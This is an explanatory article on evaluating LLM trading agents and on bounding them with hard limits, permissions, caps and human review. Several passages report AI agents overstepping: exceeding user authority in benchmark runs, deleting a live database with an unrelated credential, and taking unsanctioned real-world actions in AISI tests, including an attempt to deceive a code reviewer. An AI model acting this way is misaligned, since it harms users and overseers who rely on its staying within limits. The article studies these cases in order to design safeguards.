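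However, memory does not always lead to profit. Wang ran 43 pairs of tests in which both tests used the same model, period and random seed, but only one included real names. The runs with names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the agents held more stock, and Luna's forecasts were no better with names. An agent with a different prompt might make better use of the same memory, so the safest test period is one after the model's training data ends. Such periods are short, and they are shorter for newer models, whose training data ends later.

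A backtest can expose a model to future information through news, even if the model has no memory of the period. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with that day's closing price from 16:00. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a stock after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade, or $32 on a $10,000 position, when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at closing prices. It lost 0.067%, or $6.70, when each headline was released at its publication time and trades were made at the next opening price.

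### Luck, market exposure and the value of news

Wang's benchmark avoids this leak by withholding each headline until after the minute it was published. It covers three periods in the US stock market: the 2022 decline, the 2020 crash and rebound, and the rise from January to November 2026. An agent starts with $100,000. After every fifth market close, it chooses among 56 large stocks, then trades at the next opening price, with trading costs included. Six models completed 91 runs.

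Two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each would be a poor way to rank them. If results are roughly normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. A fund would then need about 43 runs of each version of its system to detect a two-point difference between two versions at two standard errors. Even those runs would cover only one market history, so they would not show whether the better version was also better in other markets.

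Wang also separated each return into exposure and alpha. Exposure is what a portfolio earns by holding the market or favouring a style, such as growth stocks or recent winners, and alpha is what remains. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence about any one run, because a year of daily returns can detect only an alpha of about 14% a year or more. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades also did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same days.

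To test whether the news helped the agents, Wang removed the headlines in 18 runs and gave each stock another company's headlines in 18 more. Returns changed by −0.3 points without headlines (interval −3.4 to +2.7) and by −2.2 points with the wrong headlines (interval −5.3 to +1.1). Both intervals include zero, but they are also consistent with a modest benefit from the news. The agents had given news as the reason for 29% of their normal decisions, so a reader of their explanations would probably have concluded that it mattered. Only removing the headlines showed that the agents earned about as much without them.

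These agents worked alone, used small and mid-size models without tools or long memory, and traded shares in large companies, whose prices react quickly to news. A team with its own data could do better. Wang's method for checking the test applies to any system. He planted four kinds of leak in the benchmark, including the next day's returns, and ran its leak detector. The detector missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run when it checked fixed dates, but caught all 48 planted leaks when it checked the days on which the agents made decisions.

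### What live markets add

Shadow running solves the memory problem because a model can't have been trained on prices that don't exist yet. It also tests how the system handles late data, outages and time limits, which a backtest leaves out. Paper trading is similar, but uses a simulated account that also estimates how each order would have filled. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models paper-traded stocks and cryptocurrencies for 30 days in April and May 2026, making decisions every four hours.

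Profit was an unstable measure. As the test went on, pairs of models swapped places in the return rankings 19 to 29 times, depending on the setup. Rankings based on how the models worked, such as how well they used tools or followed rules, had zero to eight swaps. Models with similar profits also differed in ways that matter for approval. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both made about 5.7% in the rule-following setup, but they passed 68% and 88% of the hard rule checks, respectively. Many violations were of the limit on holding a single asset, often because the model incorrectly added its new orders to its existing position.

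Four models also traded as teams, in which a manager called on specialists and a separate agent placed the orders. The table compares each team with a single agent on the same model, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in return | Change in maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.45 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +3.72 | +0.25 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +2.57 | +0.49 |
| Qwen3-Max | −4.39 | +2.85 |

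Teams raised returns for three of the four models and drawdowns for all four. The test covered one month and compared matched single accounts, so luck could explain much of this. Even if teams had no effect on drawdown, drawdowns would rise for all four models one time in 16. The traces show whether the roles in a team actually shared the work. GPT-5.4 gave almost all the work to one role, so its extra return is poor evidence that teamwork helps.

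*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on trading options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price until a set date. The published results come from a replay of 2025, not from live trading. Every model's median result was a loss, both around earnings announcements and with options that expire the same day. Only one of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in the earnings task, and none did in the same-day task.

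An ablation was more informative than the ranking. When Luo and colleagues hid the portfolio's state from three of the models in the same-day task, the average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, with no significant effect on returns. A fund that tested only for profit could have removed that input to save tokens without detecting the increase in drawdowns.

### The price at which a simulated order fills

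Every trading test without real orders depends on assumptions about when orders would fill and at what price. In LiveOption's same-day task, three models had small average gains when Luo and colleagues assumed that each trade cost almost nothing beyond the quoted price. When they instead assumed a cost of half the typical gap between buying and selling prices, all three gains disappeared.

The assumption can also change which system looks best. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran five language models and seven standard strategies on the same artificial prices under six sets of rules for filling orders. Xue compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between near-ideal fills and a more realistic setting with delays and costs, tau was 0.82 in calm markets but 0.21 in volatile ones,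 which means that about 26 of the 66 pairs of systems switched order. The top five were all standard strategies under near-ideal fills, but four of the top five were language models under the realistic setting.

The low figure comes from a comparison of two assets and 12 decisions, in which several strategies were almost tied. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.52. A similar comparison with ten assets gave a tau of 0.85. Xue does not claim that either group trades better. He recommends rerunning every strategy under at least one other plausible set of rules, because a strategy's own costs explained almost none of its change in rank.

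A small live trial replaces these assumptions with the broker's actual fills. Payzun and colleagues recommend shadow running and then a canary release, in which a new version handles a small share of the work while the old version handles the rest. The fund could run the canary release in a separate account with $1,000. The trial would show rejected orders, delays and real costs, but not how much a $1 million order would move the price.

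### Reading a return of 34.5%

A good headline figure can leave out a lot, as the trading system in *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The system's account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. The system includes two agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one that reads company news and one that judges the economy. Ordinary software combines their reports and builds the portfolio.

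This was a paper account, and the language models did not contribute to its result. When a model's reply is missing or unusable, the program falls back on a fixed rule, and it did so for the whole period. The gain came from ordinary software that bought about ten stocks with the strongest recent price rises. Jia and colleagues disclose this, but someone who saw only the return and a diagram of the agents would probably credit the agents.

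The account's maximum drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for SPY, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than SPY's. A fund that instead bought SPY with 2x leverage at the start would have earned about 29% before interest, with a drawdown of no more than about 13%. Taking more risk in a rising market would therefore have been enough to earn most of the account's extra return, without picking stocks well.

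To estimate what the agents would have added, Jia and colleagues replayed the period with and without them. All three versions, including one that used no language model, gained between 55.5% and 58.7%. Letting an agent set the cash reserve worked about as well as fixing it at 5%. Over the dates covered by both, the replay's return was 25.8 percentage points higher than the real account's, partly because the replay left out some leftover holdings and a period when no orders were filled. That gap is larger than the account's whole advantage over SPY, so the replay is a poor guide to what the system would earn.

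### How many clean runs are enough

Average returns reveal little about rare, serious failures, such as an order for 100 times the intended amount. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each run, and runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

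p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the fund can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,740 runs in total if one fails. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula at 90% confidence. For a limit of 5%, it requires 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. At 200 runs a day, it means one failure every five days on average. To support a claim of less than one failure per trading year, or 50,400 runs, the fund would need about 151,000 test runs without a failure. Most funds won't test that much, so they also need limits that contain the loss when an agent fails.

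The runs must also be independent and the failures visible. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 company reports, each read 30 times, and a report that causes an error does so every time, the test amounts to 100 independent runs and the limit is 3%. If the check catches only 80% of failures, the fund needs 3,750 clean runs instead of 3,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for agents hold only under assumptions that the audits do not test.

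Fewer runs are often not enough to tell whether an agent meets the required standard. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In one example, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower end of the confidence interval is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

### After a change of model, prompt or router

The 3/n calculation applies only to the version of the system that produced the runs. Payzun and colleagues advise treating a new model, prompt template, tool format or orchestration layer as a controlled change, and retesting the system on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the fund should ask for a fixed version and record which version produced each run.

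The more a system's behaviour changes, the less of the old evidence can be reused. Suppose the fund tightens a safety rule, replays its 3,000 clean runs and finds that 2,940 would have gone exactly as before. It can restart the other 60 from saved states. If none fails, the fund again has 3,000 clean runs, now for the new rule. This works only if nothing else has changed and the agents do not know about the new rule, the two conditions that Zhao, Xu and colleagues require. A new model or prompt will probably change the wording or actions in most runs, sometimes at the first step, so little of the old log can be reused.

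A new router can weaken the evidence even if every agent stays the same. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 clean runs passed through a legal specialist. Those 30 runs support only the claim that the path fails at most 10% of the time. If the new router sends a third of all tasks to the specialist, failures on that path could affect up to 3.3% of all runs, so the fund can no longer claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

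## Setting limits that do not depend on the agents' obedience

Testing will not rule out every rare failure, but a fund can decide in advance how much a single failure may cost. Suppose it wants no order above $5,000. It can write this limit into the trader agent's instructions, offer it as a setting that a customer adjusts, or build it into the program that passes orders to the broker, so that the program rejects any larger order. The last option is a hard limit, which software outside the model enforces whatever the agents decide.

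### Instructions, settings and execution software

An instruction works only if the model gives it the right weight every time. Before the crypto experiment DX Terminal Pro went live, its builders moved the sentence stating the 2.3% cost of every trade from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* reports that the share of reasoning records citing fees then rose from 3% to 74%. Some agents also treated permission to allocate "up to 33%" as a target and kept rebalancing toward it, so a maximum in a prompt can increase the amount an agent trades.

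Some settings are soft and only guide the agent, while others are hard limits enforced by software, and a user may not be able to tell which is which. DX Terminal Pro had both kinds. Owners could move a "trade size" slider between 1 and 5, which the program turned into guidance in the agent's prompt. They could also set a maximum trade size, which software checked before any trade settled. The slider worked well on average, with agents spending about 2% of their available money per trade at the lowest setting and 95% at the highest. However, a high-priority written strategy could override some of the sliders' guidance, but never the maximum. Even a hard limit has to be set low enough to matter, and owners could set the maximum anywhere from 5% to 100%, where 100% placed no restriction on trade size.

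When a soft setting and a written strategy conflict, which one prevails depends on how the builder has assembled the prompt. Barton and colleagues found that the sliders largely prevailed in DX Terminal Pro. In the same company's next system, which had the same five sliders, written strategies routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider, even though a customer who had set it low would reasonably have expected the agent to trade infrequently.

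*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls limits of this kind "Pretty Please" requests and advises against them wherever a rule is concrete enough for software to enforce. Software can enforce "hold at most 10% of the fund in one company" by comparing two numbers. But "avoid companies with weak management" needs judgment, so an instruction or an LLM judge is the best available tool for it. Some prototypes have a model translate a written policy into executable limits, though the survey by Xia and colleagues warns that this brings randomness into a layer people expect to behave the same way every time. The fund can avoid most of that risk by translating the policy once, having a person check the code, and then freezing it.

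*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared an instruction with a software check in a simulated stock market. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time. The study measured a fault called a self-match, in which a new order trades with the account's own earlier order. Without any control, this happened in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced it to 2 of 30, and the software check reduced it to zero, with or without the reminder.

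The check guaranteed zero self-matches by rejecting every order that would cause one, but it also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Only 16 of the 89 orders it rejected were self-matches. It rejected 63 because Sonnet was quoting at too many price levels, so a check for self-matches alone would probably have reduced trading much less. Instructions can also reduce trading. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which rarely matched its own orders, traded about a fifth less when it had the reminder, with no detectable benefit.

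### Permissions and caps

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. In DX Terminal Pro, the agents' credential let them swap tokens but not withdraw money, change settings or transfer ownership, so an agent that decided to empty a vault had no command for doing so. The small fund can ask its broker for a credential that allows agents to place orders but not move cash out of the account. The agents can still lose the money by trading badly, so the fund also needs caps.

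The simplest limit is a cap on what the agents cost to run. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating a budget is enough. In their main test, a 30-billion-parameter model repaired short programs on a budget of 1,532 tokens, with 544 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Tokens per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 10,088 | 73.5% |
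| Budget stated, not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Budget enforced, not stated | 630 | 53.5% |
| Budget enforced and stated | 609 | 57.9% |
| Budget enforced, unrelated sentence added | 602 | 60.7% |

When nothing enforced the token budget, agents used six times as much on average, even though they knew the budget. Most of that average came from 121 runs that continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Enforcement ended such runs but reduced the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points. Telling the agent about the enforced budget helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence. The budget was very tight, and a looser one would probably have prevented most of the runaway token use with a smaller drop in solved tasks. A stronger model might also plan better around a known budget.

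A cap can fail if the software checks it too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, describes a gateway that records the cost of a call only after the call returns and then blocks the next one. If 18 agents working in parallel have spent $9.80 of a $10 budget and each starts a $0.50 call, all 18 calls pass the check and the bill comes to $18.80. Software that reserves the estimated cost before each call would have blocked all 18. The estimate has to be high enough, though, and one version tested in the same paper reserved too little when prompts included tools.

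A limit of $5,000 per order does not stop a trading agent from sending ten such orders, so the fund also needs a cap on the total, including orders that the broker has not yet filled. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which buys contracts that pay out if an event occurs, has five hard checks outside the prompt. Three of them cap each trade, all open positions together, and all contracts that depend on the same event. The fourth closes a position whose loss exceeds a fixed share of its cost, and the fifth stops the system from opening new positions once the account's drawdown passes a threshold. The system gives a reason for each rejection that a person can audit.

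A cap on the size of an options order may not cap the loss. In an example from Wang and Saxena's *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a trader sells a put, which obliges them to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the put's buyer chooses to sell. They also buy a put that lets them sell 100 shares at $95 each, and they receive a net $1 per share for the pair. The most they can lose is ($5 − $1) × 100 = $400. If an agent leaves out the second put, the possible loss rises to about $9,900, although the order is for the same number of contracts and still bets that the price will not fall. Only software that calculates the maximum loss before the order goes out would distinguish the two orders.

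Of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena examined, 22 can place orders. Only ten of the 22 enforce some limit outside the model before a trade, and only four calculate and enforce a maximum loss. Seventeen of the 26 can trade without any required human step. These counts cover only documented safeguards, and they don't describe the whole market because the researchers picked some of the open-source projects for variety.

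They also found that the broker tastytrade requires a trial run before an order, but this does not really limit the agent placing the order, which can carry out the trial run and use the resulting token itself. Alpaca's agent interface has no confirmation step for options, but the brokerage behind it rejects every uncovered option sale, whatever the agent sends.

Regulators required hard limits of this kind before language models began trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a US rule that makes brokers with market access block orders above preset credit or capital limits. An EU rule requires algorithmic traders to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

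### Automatic exits and reversible actions

While caps limit what an agent can start, an automatic exit limits how long a losing position lasts. Suppose the fund buys 200 shares at $50 and at the same time attaches a stop, which is an instruction to sell if the price falls to $49, and a target, which is an instruction to sell if it rises to $52. If the broker holds both instructions, they work even when the agent has crashed or has become confident that the price will recover.

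The stop sets the price at which selling begins but does not guarantee the price the fund receives. If bad news arrives overnight and the shares open at $44, the fund loses $1,200 instead of the planned $200. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends that stops use prices straight from the broker or exchange, since a model may misread a price in a news feed. It also recommends limits on each position, each strategy and the whole portfolio. Where many agents trade the same stock, it recommends halting an agent that breaches a limit rather than selling its position, presumably because simultaneous forced sales would push the price down further.

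Other actions can be made reversible. When an agent deletes a file, the software can hide it at once but destroy it only after 48 hours, which gives a person time to notice and restore it. A completed trade cannot be reversed this way, because selling the shares again means accepting the new price, but a fund can delay the trade itself. The allocation team's portfolio changes only a few times a year, so its orders could easily wait a day after the final decision before going to the broker. A system that trades on this morning's news cannot wait that long and must rely on caps and exits.

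### The record of two trading fleets

Barton and colleagues provide the fullest record of how limits work when agents trade continuously. It covers DX Terminal Pro's 3,505 real-money vaults and a later fleet they followed from June to August 2026. In both fleets each agent works alone, so the record provides no evidence on whether a risk agent would have restrained a trader agent. The company that operated both systems also wrote the study, but it reported unflattering results. Only 16.2% of the vaults finished in profit, and the second fleet lost money even before fees.

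The later fleet had 500 to 599 agents over its lifetime, with about 100 active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price, have no expiry date and allow leverage. Most used paper accounts that started with $10,000, and a few users traded real money. At five times leverage, a 20% price move against a position uses up all the money behind it. The exchange liquidates the position, or forcibly closes it, shortly before that point.

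An experienced trader would normally use less leverage when prices are more volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by the volatility of the previous 24 hours.

| Volatility band | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
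| 3 | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was five in every volatility band, while positions tended to be larger in more volatile markets. If hourly returns are independent, the standard deviation of daily price movements was about 1.5% in the calmest band and 8.6% in the most volatile. At a leverage of five, these movements equal 7.5% and 43% of the money behind the position. Keeping the risk at 7.5% in the most volatile band would have required leverage of about 0.9. Barton and colleagues want the trading tool to make this adjustment, instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt.

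The agents did roughly what people had configured, so disobedience does not explain the pattern. When users named a level of leverage in their strategy, the agents followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84), and a higher risk tolerance setting also raised leverage. The configuration did not change with the market. A hard limit would have helped by correcting a poor choice that the agents were carrying out.

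Agents that combined a momentum strategy, which buys what has recently risen, with the maximum trading-frequency setting held about 11% of all positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations, or 62%. This implies that roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, against about 1.4% of all others. None of the 411 momentum positions with a lower frequency setting were liquidated. Users chose their own settings, so something else about those users' strategies may have contributed, but an operator could refuse the combination or cap its leverage without knowing the exact cause.

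Barton and colleagues also trained a classifier to flag dangerous orders after an agent had written them. When it flagged 10% of positions, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations. Flagging the dangerous combination of settings would have caught 128 with about the same number of flags. The comparison is biased towards this simple rule, because they discovered the combination by looking at the same liquidations. Even so, the rule is worth trying first on new data.

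Having the model calculate its own risk did not help. Agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. They chose the same position sizes as agents that had not stated this distance, and were liquidated more often (5.8% against 1.2%). The statement probably did not cause the extra liquidations, because Barton and colleagues think agents stated the distance more often when they intended an aggressive trade. A program that calculates the distance can reject an order that an agent might place even after stating the distance correctly.

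Automatic exits helped by limiting the damage from bad positions, though they cannot make the agents choose good ones. In a paired comparison, a stop at 2% and a target at 4%, both attached when the position opened, improved the result by 39 basis points (0.39%) per position, or $19.50 on a $5,000 position. The 95% interval was 21 to 57 basis points. About 60% of the gain came from avoiding liquidations. Eleven of the 16 exit policies tested beat the agents' own exits, but none was profitable. The best lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, though its interval, from −25 to 8, includes zero.

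These figures are less certain because the agents traded in paper accounts. The accounts did not include slippage, the difference between the expected price and the one a trader gets, so real stops would often have sold at worse prices. They also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would, so liquidations with real money would have come earlier and been larger.

The protective exits also sometimes failed to attach. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without exits, and the system could not retry. An agent that relies on a missing exit may be worse off than one that accounts for having none. Barton and colleagues therefore recommend a single order that opens the position and sets its exit together, so that the position doesn't open if the exit can't be set.

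Agents can also keep following an instruction after the user has withdrawn it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy whose text had already been deleted, and still cited it three weeks later. Barton and colleagues list this as one way an agent's memory can contaminate its decisions. A fund that withdraws an instruction should therefore search the agents' stored notes for copies. Withdrawing a permission makes an agent's next attempt fail, whatever its notes contain.

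Limits on each account do not control the total across all accounts. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour, which no vault's own cap could have prevented. An operator that wants to limit such herding needs a cap across all accounts and a rule for which customers' orders go through once the total reaches that cap.

### When access is wider than authority

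Outside finance, the most common limit is the user's request itself. A user may ask an agent only to suggest which emails to delete, but the agent usually needs access to the mailbox, and that access may include the delete command. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, measured how often agents overstep in such situations. It used 286 test tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

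Each task specified the user's request, what counted as completing it, and which actions fell outside it. In one task, the user asked the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. Posting on the forum from the user's account was outside the request. The researchers deliberately left such actions technically possible, but every task could be completed without them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposed action outside the request. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

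Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.1% at high, 19.3% at low), and agents that completed the task overstepped about as often as the average. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in the material (17.6%), so screening for attacks would miss a large part of the problem. Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although the agents themselves chose when to ask.

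The 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks come from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each task contains some pressure to do so. Some requests also leave the boundary implicit, so part of the figure may reflect ambiguity. But the test counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task and misses any others. An LLM judge decided which runs contained a listed action, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with it on 97.

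The newer *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) helps explain how agents overstep in business tasks. In more than 99% of 6,246 runs, the agent read something before acting, but often not the policy that determined whether it had permission. In 32.8% of runs where the agent lacked permission, it did harm before it had enough evidence to know this, compared with 7.2% for GPT-6 Astra. When the four strongest configurations gathered enough evidence first, they made the right decision in at least 97% of cases where they lacked permission. This suggests a useful hard limit on the order of steps, in which software keeps a protected record closed until the agent has retrieved the policy that covers it.

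On 24 April 2026, an overly broad credential let a coding agent delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database, using a token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups as well.

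The agent had been given written rules against destructive actions, but Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". He also wrote that Railway, the hosting company, offered no tokens with narrower powers. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens did exist, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path gave the broadest access. In both accounts, the person who created the token did not know what it could do.

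Delaying deletions so that they can be reversed protects a company only if the delay applies to every way of deleting data, including ways that its own staff never use. Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions that customers made through its website, but the older interface that the agent used had none. Railway has since added a delay there and also delays the deletion of backups. When Crane wrote his post, he believed that three months of data were gone, but Railway had separate disaster backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. By then, Crane's customers had spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings by hand.

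The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar mistake with internet access. In July 2026 it tested seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

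The agents reached the internet without breaking out of the sandbox, because access was already open. AISI had not told them to keep away from real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no solution within its intended bounds. The institute does not know to what extent the agents believed the exercise was fictional. These conditions make the rate a poor guide to ordinary use, but they matter less for choosing a limit, because a network filter that allowed only the necessary downloads would have worked whatever the agents believed.

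AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls to these tests. The small fund can apply the same rule to its analyst agent, which needs to read company filings and a few news services. Its software can allow requests only to those sites. If the agent later needs another source, a person can add it to the list of allowed sites, but the agent never has permission to edit the list.

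## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Hard limits don't prevent every bad action. The small fund's trader agent is allowed to place any order up to $5,000, including one for shares in the wrong company. The fund therefore has to decide which permitted actions should require a person's approval.

### Seven arrangements

The fund can choose among these arrangements or combine them.

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
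|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Nothing happens without consent | It takes the most time, and attention fades |
| A person approves a plan or policy, which the agents carry out | The person judges the aim and the method together, before either costs anything | The agents can carry out a good plan badly |
| A person approves actions above a threshold | Attention goes to the largest possible losses | Many small actions can add up to a large one |
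| The agent asks when it is unsure | Questions concentrate on ambiguous work | A confident mistake prompts no question |
| A person reviews a random sample | It measures the error rate cheaply | Most individual errors go through |
| A person watches live and can step in | The work does not wait | Fast actions finish before anyone reacts |
| A person reviews the record afterwards | The results are known and there is time to think | It cannot prevent the first loss |

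People seem to give plans more thought than single commands. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. However, users may also reject a plan over taste or scope, and most commands are routine, so the gap does not prove that users find more errors in plans. The fund could have a person approve a plan each morning, such as cutting bank shares from 15% of the portfolio to 10% by Friday, and have software check every order against the plan.

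Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. An analyst agent that misreads thousands as millions is not uncertain and so won't ask, which means the fund using it cannot rely on the agent's questions alone.

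Random samples are good for finding repeated faults. Suppose the system places 200 orders a day, a fault affects 2% of them, and a person reads 20 orders a day, chosen at random. After five days, the chance that at least one of the 100 orders read had the fault is 87% (1 − 0.98^100). By then about 20 faulty orders have gone out.

### What a review is worth

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the review. A review pays for itself when

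p × d × L > c

Suppose 1% of a fund's orders are wrong, each wrong order loses $2,000, and each review costs $5 of someone's time. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $18 per review, well above the cost. A reviewer who catches 20% saves only $4, a net loss of $1 per review. Reviews break even at a catch rate of 25%.

A person who approves five orders a day may read each one carefully, but the same person may start clicking through them when there are 200. Requiring approval routinely can therefore make it useless as a check.

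Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. If f is the chance that they refuse a correct action and K is what that refusal costs, the net value of a review is

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × K − c

With d at 0.9, f at 5% and K at $100, the net value falls from $13 to about $8. Even a small rate of mistaken refusals lowers the value this much because 99% of the orders are correct.

Reviewing only selected actions can raise p, and it leaves more time for each case, which should raise d. Of 200 orders a day, two are wrong on average. A tired reviewer who looks at all 200 and catches 20% of the errors saves the fund $800 and costs it $1,000. If a simple rule instead picks out the 40 largest or most unusual orders, these contain 80% of the errors, and the reviewer now catches 90% of those, the saving rises to $2,880 and the cost drops to $200. Even if the 40 orders were chosen at random, the reviewer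 would save $720, nearly as much as by skimming all 200.

The calculation uses averages, so it suits losses the fund can absorb many times over but is a poor guide to an error that could end the fund. The fund must also provide human oversight where the law requires it, whatever the calculation shows.

### How much reviewers catch

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, which gives one measured value of d. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the illustrative prices above, a review would be worth $3.40 early on and $1 later. The fund's staff would have more at stake than the testers, but they might well tire in the same way.

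Many users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. Before automatic review became the default in Claude Code, newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and experienced users may give it harder work. The interruption rate also does not measure how many serious errors the interruptions stopped.

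*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

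Even people who check an agent's work carefully miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the checks provided, and in two it passed those checks but contained a defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

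A fund would therefore learn little by asking its reviewers how sure they are. The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time went into the repair.

Visible failures may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

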